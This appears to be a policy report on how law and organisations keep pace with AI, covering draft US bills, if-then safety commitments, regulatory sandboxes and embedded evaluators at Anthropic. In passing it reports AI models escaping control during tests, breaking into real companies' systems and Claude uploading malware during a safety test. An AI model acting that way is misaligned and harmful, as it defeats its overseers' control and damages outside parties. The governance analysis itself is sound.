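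All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office had announced its outline on 19 November, so the sponsors turned it into a draft in about two weeks.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, or sixfold if it doubled every seven. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately. For the first year and a half, the government would therefore have its most drastic power without most of the testing that should help it decide when to use it.

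A shorter period would risk leaving a new regulator too little time to hire experts and write standards. The European bodies had 23 months from receiving their request and still missed the deadline. Although 18 months could be too long given the pace of AI, the regulator might still not finish its work in that time.

The executive branch can act sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can also drop such a policy quickly, as happened with the 2023 executive order.

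### Why Anthropic first asked only for transparency

In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei welcomed policymakers' growing willingness to act but worried that their first steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI. He argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He did not explain how he arrived at a year, so the figure is best read as an informed impression.

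Amodei also explained why Anthropic had not asked for stricter laws earlier. By 2023 the company believed that AI might one day escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have forced companies to do pointless paperwork and still missed the real risks. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma as one reason for caution, and added that many policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology.

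Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It wanted developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use this evidence to write more precise rules.

Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and he would base them on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Amodei would use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, so his proposal could miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when it is run with enough computing power.

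Critics doubt that Anthropic's own legislative proposals match this argument. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the company's leaked draft bill was much weaker than July's FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would change the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

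It is also unclear how much transparency achieved. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. But the incidents the groups cited became public partly because companies disclosed them, so transparency did supply some of the evidence Amodei had hoped for.

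### When waiting is worth it

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that the best response to a widening gap between law and technology is often to wait. He borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that can build a factory now or next year gains something by keeping the choice open, because it may learn that the factory would lose money. A legislature that postpones a law keeps a similar option.

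Suppose a law would cost companies 40 to obey, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, the law prevents harm worth 100. Passing it now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10

If the legislature waits a year, it finds out whether the danger is real and passes the law only if it is. By then the danger will have done some of its harm, L. Waiting is worth

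0.5 × (100 − L − 40) = 30 − L/2

The legislature should therefore wait if L is less than 40. The next table changes one assumption at a time, still with invented figures.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 30 − L/2 | L is under 40 |
| The law costs 70 if it comes a year later | 10 | 15 − L/2 | L is under 10 |
| The legislature can repeal an unnecessary law after a year, when it has cost only 10 | 25 | 30 − L/2 | L is under 10 |

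The second row adds the other half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it. The third row shows why the argument depends on laws being hard to undo. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, would make early action less risky. Waiting has no value if all of the harm comes from an irreversible catastrophe that could happen in a single year.

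Waiting also has value only if the legislature learns something while it waits. This is a point in favour of Amodei's early transparency laws, which were meant to produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that don't work and delay may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Rinehart published his argument in February 2025, before AI models had broken into real companies during tests. Lawmakers have since learned much of what they might have been waiting to learn about cybersecurity. The case for waiting is still reasonable for dangers whose form remains unclear. Even then, delay forces companies to plan without knowing what the rules will be, as Rinehart himself points out.

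### The law that already applies

Existing law still applies to AI while a legislature waits to act. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued against special laws for computers by comparing them to a "law of the horse", which is unnecessary because ordinary contract and liability law already cover horse sales and injuries from kicks. Rinehart makes a similar case for AI. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents in the United States, and also points to court cases on discrimination by algorithms and to powers to protect consumers and recall products.

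Regulators can also act quickly under existing law. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release. The AI Act's duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT began about two years and eight months after the release.

Currie and colleagues think Easterbrook's view no longer holds, because AI is opaque, can act on its own and can cause harm across a whole society. Bengio and colleagues, more cautiously, note that victims can already seek compensation under existing law, but that it is uncertain how well this will work. Harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the user may all share responsibility.

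Claude's upload of malware during a safety test shows how existing law can leave liability unclear. Negligence law might well cover the damage, but a court would have to decide whether Anthropic or the outside company that built the test should have checked the internet connection. The SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable in many such cases.

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that the familiar story of law lagging behind technology hides several different legal problems. AI offers examples of at least four:

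- **A rule is missing.** Congress has set no binding safety standards for frontier models.
- **A rule exists but its application is unclear.** Courts may struggle to decide who pays for damage by an AI agent.
- **A rule covers the wrong cases.** A compute threshold can miss a model that becomes powerful through heavy computing at the time of use.
- **A rule has outlived its reason.** A drug regulator might still require animal tests after a better method exists.

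A faster legislature would help most with the first. A court or regulator could often deal with the second without a new statute. Passing the same kind of rule sooner would not have helped with the third, because lawmakers did not know which measure would remain useful. The fourth calls for removing a rule, and a count of new laws would miss the removal or even score it as a step backwards.

### What would count as keeping up

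There is no agreed measure of adequate AI regulation, so the length of the legal lag depends heavily on how it is defined. For general-purpose models in Europe, the lag from ChatGPT's release was about 32 months if it ended when the legal duties began, and 44 months if it ended when enforcement began. If it ends only when companies have official standards to follow, it has not ended yet. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so one could even argue that the law came first.

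Counting laws or official documents does not solve this. Rinehart's 500 documents show that American officials have been busy, but not whether anyone is safer. Ogburn could judge the old liability laws better because he had figures for injuries and for how long workers waited to be paid. A comparable measure for AI would be how long it takes people affected by a harmful incident to learn of it or receive compensation. The Australian authorities, for example, waited about three months to learn what an OpenAI agent had done on a government website.

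## Changing workflows, staffing and review cycles

Organisations can adapt faster without waiting for new laws. They can redesign work around AI, hire people who understand it and review their procedures more often. Many advisers recommend these steps, but researchers have tested few of them in trials.

### Redesigning the whole workflow

A company that adds AI to one step of a workflow keeps all the other steps and the waiting time between them. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) therefore recommends redesigning workflows from end to end. The paper reviews 197 scholarly articles, but for this recommendation it relies on a McKinsey report in which 90 per cent of companies had invested in AI and fewer than 40 per cent reported measurable gains. Those figures show that many companies gain little from AI, but they don't show whether redesigning workflows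 would help.

McKinsey's *From adoption to impact* makes a more direct comparison, using a survey of 750 employees and leaders. In organisations that mostly just give their staff general-purpose AI tools, 32 per cent of leaders said AI had brought real value to the business where workflows had been redesigned, compared with 6 per cent where workflows had stayed the same.

Even so, about two-thirds of the leaders who reported a redesign did not report such value. Leaders who are pleased with AI may also be more likely to call their changes a redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change.

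### An approval process with five steps

Imagine a company that handles 100 purchase requests a week. Each request goes to five people in turn and waits an average of two working days for each of them, because they deal with requests in batches. A request takes 105 minutes of staff time in total, but ten working days to complete.

If the company gave its lawyers an AI tool that halved the time they need to read a contract, staff time would fall to 75 minutes, but a request would still take ten days. The company could instead change the whole process:

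| Step | Staff time before | What changes | Average staff time after | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the form is complete | 10 minutes | Automate with ordinary software | 0 | Head of purchasing |
| 2. Confirm that the team needs the purchase | 10 minutes | Keep | 10 minutes | The team's manager |
| 3. Read the contract | 60 minutes | AI reads all 100; a lawyer also reads the 20 unusual ones and a random 8 of the other 80 | 17 minutes | Head of legal |
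| 4. Check the price against the budget | 20 minutes | Automate with ordinary software | 0 | Head of finance |
| 5. Get a director's signature | 5 minutes | Drop | 0 | The team's manager |

Staff time falls to about 27 minutes. The 72 requests that don't go to the lawyer take two days and the other 28 take four, an average of about two and a half days. Most of this gain has little to do with AI. Six of the seven and a half days saved come from steps 1, 4 and 5, which the company could have automated or dropped years earlier.

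Dropping the director's signature makes it easier for a manager to buy from a friend's firm. The director could reduce this risk by looking through a list of purchases every month.

MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* describes a book by Paul Cheek, who argues that companies lose ground when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently. On that view, lawyers might stop reading routine contracts altogether, but the company would then have no regular way to find out how often the AI misses a harmful clause.

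The head of legal could also use the sample to decide when to reopen the design. Lawyers take ten weeks to sample 80 contracts. If the AI missed a clause in three or more of them, the head of legal could send all contracts back to the lawyers. If the AI misses a harmful clause in 1 per cent of routine contracts, each set of 80 has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching that threshold. If the AI misses a harmful clause in 5 per cent of them, the chance is 77 per cent.

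Ten weeks is a long time when AI developers release new models every few months, so the company would also need to revisit the design whenever it changes models. It could first test the new model on contracts that lawyers have already read. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell describe a proposal for AI agents to record the information they used, the policies they checked and the exceptions they made. These records would help the head of legal find out why a clause got through.

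The new process depends on people who can deal with the 20 unusual contracts. *Skill Deprioritization* tracked companies' hiring for a year before and after generative AI arrived, and found that demand fell for skills in monitoring, handling exceptions and dividing up tasks. Other economic changes at the time may explain part of the fall. But a company that stops hiring for these skills could have nobody able to take over when the trigger goes off.

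### Mollick's four arrangements

A single process is a small part of a company. Mollick and his collaborator Lilach Mollick describe four ways for a whole organisation to use AI. They ask whether AI takes part in the work or serves as a shared tool, and whether the organisation roughly keeps its structure or changes it deeply. The definitions in this table follow Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Learning to work together with AI*:

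| | The structure stays roughly the same | The structure changes deeply |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takes part in the work** | Teammate: AI joins an existing team | Dark and twilight factories: AI agents carry out entire projects, with little or some human involvement |
| **AI is a shared tool** | Shared skills: people work with AI individually but draw on common knowledge and methods | Organisational operating system: the organisation coordinates its activities through AI |

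In the purchasing example, a teammate might answer questions about contracts in the legal team's group chat. With shared skills, every employee's AI would use the same checklist, which the lawyers wrote. A twilight factory would handle routine purchases from request to payment while people checked some of them. An operating system would also route each request to a department and track its progress. An organisation can use several of these arrangements at once.

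Mollick has tried Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that puts Claude into a team's Slack channels. Neither the team nor Claude had a clear definition of Claude's role, which could have been assistant, colleague or coordinator. Claude followed instructions from everyone and produced a lot of material, with confusing results. The AI agent that Google placed in its teams had similar trouble with unwritten rules.

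Agreeing on roles in advance might help. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite research in which setting goals and clarifying roles before a task improved the performance of human-AI teams. Hoeijmakers likewise favours an AI that belongs to a team, with a specific role the team has agreed on.

Shared skills need continuing support. MIT Sloan describes research on two organisations whose employees developed their own uses for AI. NE Health kept offering workshops and assigned technical experts to important projects, and now has 141 AI applications in use. LegalCo provided training at the start but little support afterwards. Its employees found the extra work a burden and stopped experimenting. A comparison of two organisations cannot show that support caused the difference, but the pattern is consistent with the Indian textile experiment, in which factories adopted far more new practices when consultants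 stayed to help.

According to Hoeijmakers, Mollick also thinks better models will need fewer instructions on how to do a task, so the lasting value of shared skills may lie in describing how a particular organisation works. If so, organisations should put most of their effort into knowledge the next model won't have, such as which supplier needs special treatment and who can approve an exception.

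### Which advice rests on trials

The best-tested advice comes from trials that had nothing to do with AI:

| Advice | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pay workers who would lose by a change | Football makers in Pakistan | Randomised trial, but small and not about AI |
| Give managers practical help with new routines | Textile factories in India | Randomised trial, but small and not about AI |
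| Give AI a clear role in a team | Research cited by Yalcinkaya and Bidwell | Studies of teams, some from before today's AI agents |
| Keep supporting staff after the first training | Two organisations described by MIT Sloan | Case comparison |
| Redesign whole workflows | McKinsey's survey | Leaders' own reports |
| Choose among the four arrangements | Mollick's work with companies and his own team | An adviser's experience |

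*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a field experiment on teamwork that examined how AI affects performance, social engagement and the way people combine their expertise. The experiment is relevant to the teammate arrangement, but it does not compare a redesigned organisation with an unchanged one. The two arrangements that change an organisation most have the least evidence supporting them, so it makes sense to try them first in work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

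### A framework for public institutions

Public bodies often have less freedom to experiment, because people cannot take a benefit claim or court case elsewhere. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a six-part framework for ministries, courts, regulators and other public bodies. An agency that uses AI to draft decisions on benefit claims can illustrate the six parts.

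The agency would first monitor AI capability, including how long AI can work unaided, which tools it can use and how reliable it is in the agency's own field. The aim is to notice when a new kind of harm or delegation becomes possible. METR's software tests would help the agency track how long AI can work unaided, but they are a poor guide to how AI handles benefit claims. For that, the agency could test each new model on old claims whose correct outcomes the agency already knows.

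It would then sort its uses of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily it can reverse a mistake. For example, a wrongly refused claim matters more than a clumsy letter. For the riskier uses, it would agree in advance on triggers for action. If errors rose above a set limit, for instance, officials would go back to deciding every claim themselves.

The agency would also combine several safeguards, such as access limits, logs and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Every important project would need a plan for reorganising the work, including who is accountable and who can overrule the AI. The agency would review these arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and examine near misses and model updates as well as incidents.

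Xavier wants such plans to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at about its current rate or speeds up. He draws on scenarios from the OECD, which considers the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. If the agency dismissed half of its caseworkers because it expected next year's model to be reliable, a slowdown would make its plan fail. The plan would also fail if progress sped up and the agency had left its appeals system unprotected because AI cannot yet write convincing fraudulent appeals in bulk.

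A fixed review cycle does not meet this requirement by itself. If AI progress became twice as fast, an agency that switched from half-yearly to quarterly reviews would still face as much progress between reviews as it does now. This is a good reason to combine scheduled reviews with triggers that can start a review at any time.

Xavier built the framework from reports and earlier research and did not test it. It is also demanding for a small agency, which may have nobody able to judge a new model. Several agencies could share a monitoring team, but the government would still have to hire one.

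### Hiring people who can test AI

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its job advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, published in March 2026 under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, put its staff at around 250. Its June advert, *Director AISI*, put the number at approximately 200, more than 100 of them technical. The adverts may have counted contractors or people on loan differently.

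Most offers for technical research posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*. At the top level, a special technical allowance makes up almost half the pay. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, an equal co-leader, would earn at most £162,500. The institute is therefore willing to break with the usual civil service pay structure to recruit people with technical skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector.

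Hiring speed was a separate problem. The British civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, but AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked the commission for help, and the commission let it fill a small number of posts of a certain type without open competition, as long as it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported on its hiring. The commission later raised the limit on posts and extended the method to other organisations. The commission gives no figure for how long the institute now takes to hire, and candidates can still face six stages of selection.

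Security checks can add to the delay. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The British advert for a deputy director was open only to people who already had clearance, which avoided such a wait but probably excluded most applicants from AI companies.

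Slow hiring also leaves a team permanently short of staff. If 20 people a year leave a team of 100 and each replacement takes six months to arrive, about ten posts are empty at any time. If replacements arrive in a month, fewer than two are empty.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had trouble keeping a leader. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July that its head had resigned three months after being selected. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*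 (2026) describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in June, that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding. The bill might make the centre more stable, but higher pay alone would not protect its independence.

LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of AI specialists on staff at competitive salaries, and that its pay ceilings would probably prevent this anyway. It proposes arrangements for bringing in outside experts quickly during a crisis. Such arrangements would help with a sudden cyberattack but would be less useful for continuous monitoring. Many of the experts would also come from the companies the government needs to check.

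Staff also need access to the models they test, and the British institute has no legal power to demand it. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute went without access for 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The British government promised it another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but extra funding cannot make up for a lack of access to models.

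### Can more governance mean less control?

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, argues that accumulated procedure limits what governments can do with AI. Agencies keep adding rules and rarely remove old ones, so any new tool has to satisfy all of them. Mollick makes a similar complaint about companies in an article summarised in Microsoft's *AI at work*, blaming IT governance and risk-averse processes for holding AI back.

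The British institute needed special hiring rules, which supports Pahlka's argument. But open competition also stops officials from giving jobs to their friends. The commission kept some of that protection by monitoring the institute's hiring and publishing the exceptions it approved for senior posts.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more governance can weaken an organisation's control over its AI. As regulation grows, organisations divide responsibility among more departments and set up committees that cannot stop anything. They also come to rely on outside suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect. When something goes wrong, people with overlapping duties may hesitate to act. Frimpong wants someone to have clear authority to pause an AI system, but does not oppose regulation.

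Extra layers of review can catch faults before an AI system goes into use, but they can also delay the response to faults found afterwards. Suppose five departments review a bank's lending AI. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault, together they have an 83 per cent chance of catching it before launch. But if the AI starts refusing loans unfairly, and all five must approve a shutdown in turn, taking a day each, stopping it takes five days. The bank could avoid this delay by requiring all five to agree before launch but letting any one of them stop the system, though it would have to accept more false alarms.

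OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that more procedure doesn't always slow intervention. The company added monitoring and a duty to pause dangerous activity, then stopped its next escape in hours instead of weeks. However, those rules gave staff more power to intervene, as Frimpong recommends.

Frimpong offers six propositions but tests none. The fourth, that added layers of procedure make intervention slower and less coherent, would be fairly easy to check. A regulator could run unannounced drills in which it reports a fault in a bank's lending AI and times how long the bank takes to reach the point of shutting it down. It could repeat the drills after a new rule takes effect and compare the change in response time with the change at similar banks the rule does not cover. Comparing banks only with each other would be misleading, because those with the riskiest AI may have both more procedures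 and harder decisions to make.

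## Rules built to be revised

An organisation that reviews its AI procedures every three months may still have to follow a law that nobody has reviewed for ten years. Lawmakers can shorten this legal lag by deciding in advance how a rule will change. They already have several ways to do this:

| Design | What starts a revision | Who decides | Usual pace | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | An expiry date | The legislature | Years | Routine renewal or accidental expiry |
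| Planned review | A date set in the law | Usually an agency | Years | Late or superficial reviews |
| Regulatory sandbox | Results of a supervised trial | The regulator | Months for an exemption, longer for a new rule | The trial is too small to reveal the harm |
| Soft law, such as codes and standards | Agreement that the code is out of date | Companies, standards bodies or governments | Weeks to years | Nobody enforces the code |
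| Broad legal duty with details left to an agency | New evidence or a new product | The agency | Months to years | The agency lacks experts, or a court overrules it |

### Expiry dates and planned reviews

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that a sunset clause reverses the burden of proof, because supporters of a rule have to show that it works before the legislature renews it. In practice, legislatures can renew a law without much evidence. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse by accident. An American law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 because Congress could not agree on the funding bill that would have extended it.

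Dickinson and Frazier also recommend "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having the expertise to judge AI tests. The European Union had to pass an amendment to postpone its high-risk AI duties when the technical standards were late. A sunrise clause could have postponed them automatically. But if a law can't start until an agency has enough expertise, opponents could block it indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency.

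Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will use these tools well, because legislators would have to pay for studies and explain revisions that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. They would rather rely mainly on courts, which can apply general standards such as reasonable care to new facts. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and American courts spent decades adjusting negligence rules while many injured factory workers went uncompensated.

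In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that both gather new evidence and revise their rules in response, and found only a few. In one such programme, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on major air pollutants every five years, with advice from outside scientists. It set its first limits for fine particles in 1997 and completed later reviews in 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to nine years apart. The 2020 review left the limits unchanged, but under a new president the agency tightened one of them in 2024. The legal deadline made officials return to the evidence, which is more than most laws achieve, but a rule about AI tests could be badly out of date after six years.

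### Trying things on a small scale

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2* distinguishes this from a pilot, in which the regulator tests a new rule on a small scale before applying it widely. A sandbox mostly produces evidence about products, so the regulator still has to turn that evidence into a better rule.

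Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that entered at different times and found that, after entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital and were about 50 per cent more likely to raise any. The authority chose which firms to admit, so some might have attracted investors anyway, although comparing earlier and later entrants reduces this problem. The figures don't show whether customers were safer or whether the authority's rules improved.

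Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If an AI financial adviser ruins one customer in 10,000, a trial with 500 customers has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Limiting the number of customers also does little to contain a model that can attack outside computers.

### Codes without penalties, and duties without details

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that courts cannot directly enforce. Companies and governments can revise them faster than legislation and apply them across borders. Gary Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) describes a database of 634 soft law programmes for AI. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

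Marchant found that soft law works better when it has legitimacy and some indirect enforcement. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a code, and courts may hold such companies liable for harm. Marchant concedes that AI is a harder case because some guidelines, such as not using AI to manipulate people, would require companies to give up profits. Margan adds that companies can pretend to comply, as some did when they exaggerated their environmental record.

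A broad legal duty gives a regulator more power and leaves the details easy to change. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator can revise the codes of practice that explain this duty with a minister's consent, without a new act of Parliament. An employer prosecuted after ignoring a code must show that it met the duty in some other way.

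An equivalent duty for AI developers could require them to keep models under control during tests, and a code could specify the monitoring. The regulator would need enough experts to keep the code current. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to state more precisely which details the agency may decide.

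### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

An if-then commitment requires safeguards when a model reaches a specified capability, rather than by a set date. A company might promise that if a model can substantially help an amateur to make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without strong filters and protection against theft. The company has to define the dangerous capability, choose a test for it and specify the safeguard in advance. It also has to state what it will do if the safeguard isn't ready, which may mean delaying the release or stopping training.

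METR set out the basic components of such policies, which it called "responsible scaling policies", in September 2023. By February 2025, METR's list of published safety policies included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The advantage is that nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive. But the company has to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, because the model can improve between tests and while engineers build the safeguard. If the company tests every T months, needs L months to build the safeguard, and the capability doubles every D months, the trigger should be no higher than

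danger level ÷ 2^((T + L)/D)

If a company tests every three months, needs two months to build the safeguard, and the capability doubles every four months, it should set the trigger at 42 per cent of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger should be at 18 per cent. A company that never revisits its trigger could therefore be too late even if it runs every test on schedule. The formula also assumes a reliable measure of the capability, and for many dangers nobody has one.

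The choice of test matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI's trigger for safeguards during development was a "Critical" rating, which the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did not have. The trigger did not cover the actual problem, a model misbehaving during testing.

### Which promises the companies kept

Anthropic followed its policy in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the policy's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it released the model with stricter security and filters. OpenAI likewise gave Astra a Critical rating in September 2026.

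Other promises became weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards could not keep up, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace. It promised regular public risk reports instead.

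These examples suggest that companies find it easier to keep a promise to add safeguards than a promise to stop while their competitors continue. There are too few cases to be certain, and Anthropic did later delay training voluntarily. But a company that writes its own trigger can also rewrite it just before complying becomes expensive. A law could remove that option and bind the company's competitors too, although the legislature would then need a quick way to replace a bad test.

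The risk reports Anthropic promised have at least given outsiders something to correct. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then published an updated review because it expected the public version to change. A company can make such corrections in weeks, but it still decides whether to make them.

### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents. It would license private regulators that showed they could meet it, and every AI company would have to hire one. Each private regulator would write its own technical rules and could revise them as soon as it found a better test. The government could revoke a regulator's licence if its clients caused too much harm.

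Competition should reward private regulators for finding cheaper and more accurate methods. But because AI companies would choose and pay them, they might compete on leniency instead. Suppose leniency brings a private regulator an extra $2 million in profit a year, and its licence is worth $30 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a one in 15 chance each year of detecting it and revoking the licence. The government would need enough experts to repeat some of the tests, so private regulators would reduce its need for staff but not remove it. If only two firms could test frontier models, the government might also hesitate to revoke either firm's licence.

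An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

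A government could copy this by assigning private regulators to AI companies, so that the regulators compete to impress the government rather than their clients. But someone else can check a pollution reading by taking their own measurement. If a private regulator wrongly approves a model that causes a catastrophe only rarely, the government may not find out in time.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

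An outside review of a finished report comes too late to catch many problems during training. In September 2026 Amodei therefore committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators who will check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. They can discover much earlier that a rule no longer works, though they don't revise it themselves.

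Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners can question staff and demand records, and the public agencies they work for can order a bank to change its practices. But examiners can become less effective as they grow familiar with the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

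METR had already run a short trial of closer access for its risk report of early 2026, when four companies let it use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited written reasoning. The longer arrangement with Anthropic began on 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two also have a business partnership to help companies adopt Claude.

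Access has already revealed information that had not been made public. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that an outsider who had seen only the public version could not have made.

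*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove confidential details. In November, Anthropic required it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most useful, arguing that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how large the gap is, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

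In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that, for now, this evidence matters more than a verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has no clear standard to audit against. Published evidence would let competitors learn from one another's safety work and help outside scientists develop standards. It would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

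Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR cannot do the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's new funding, around $71 million in commitments over six months, should help with staffing. But it is hard to stop Anthropic from withdrawing METR's authority without a law. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and lose only some of its reputation.

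Such a law could make access compulsory and let a public body choose the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

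The Accord is a clear case of soft law. The signatories agreed to it much faster than Congress could have passed a statute, but they face no legal penalty for ignoring it. It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations and sets no conditions that would trigger them. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

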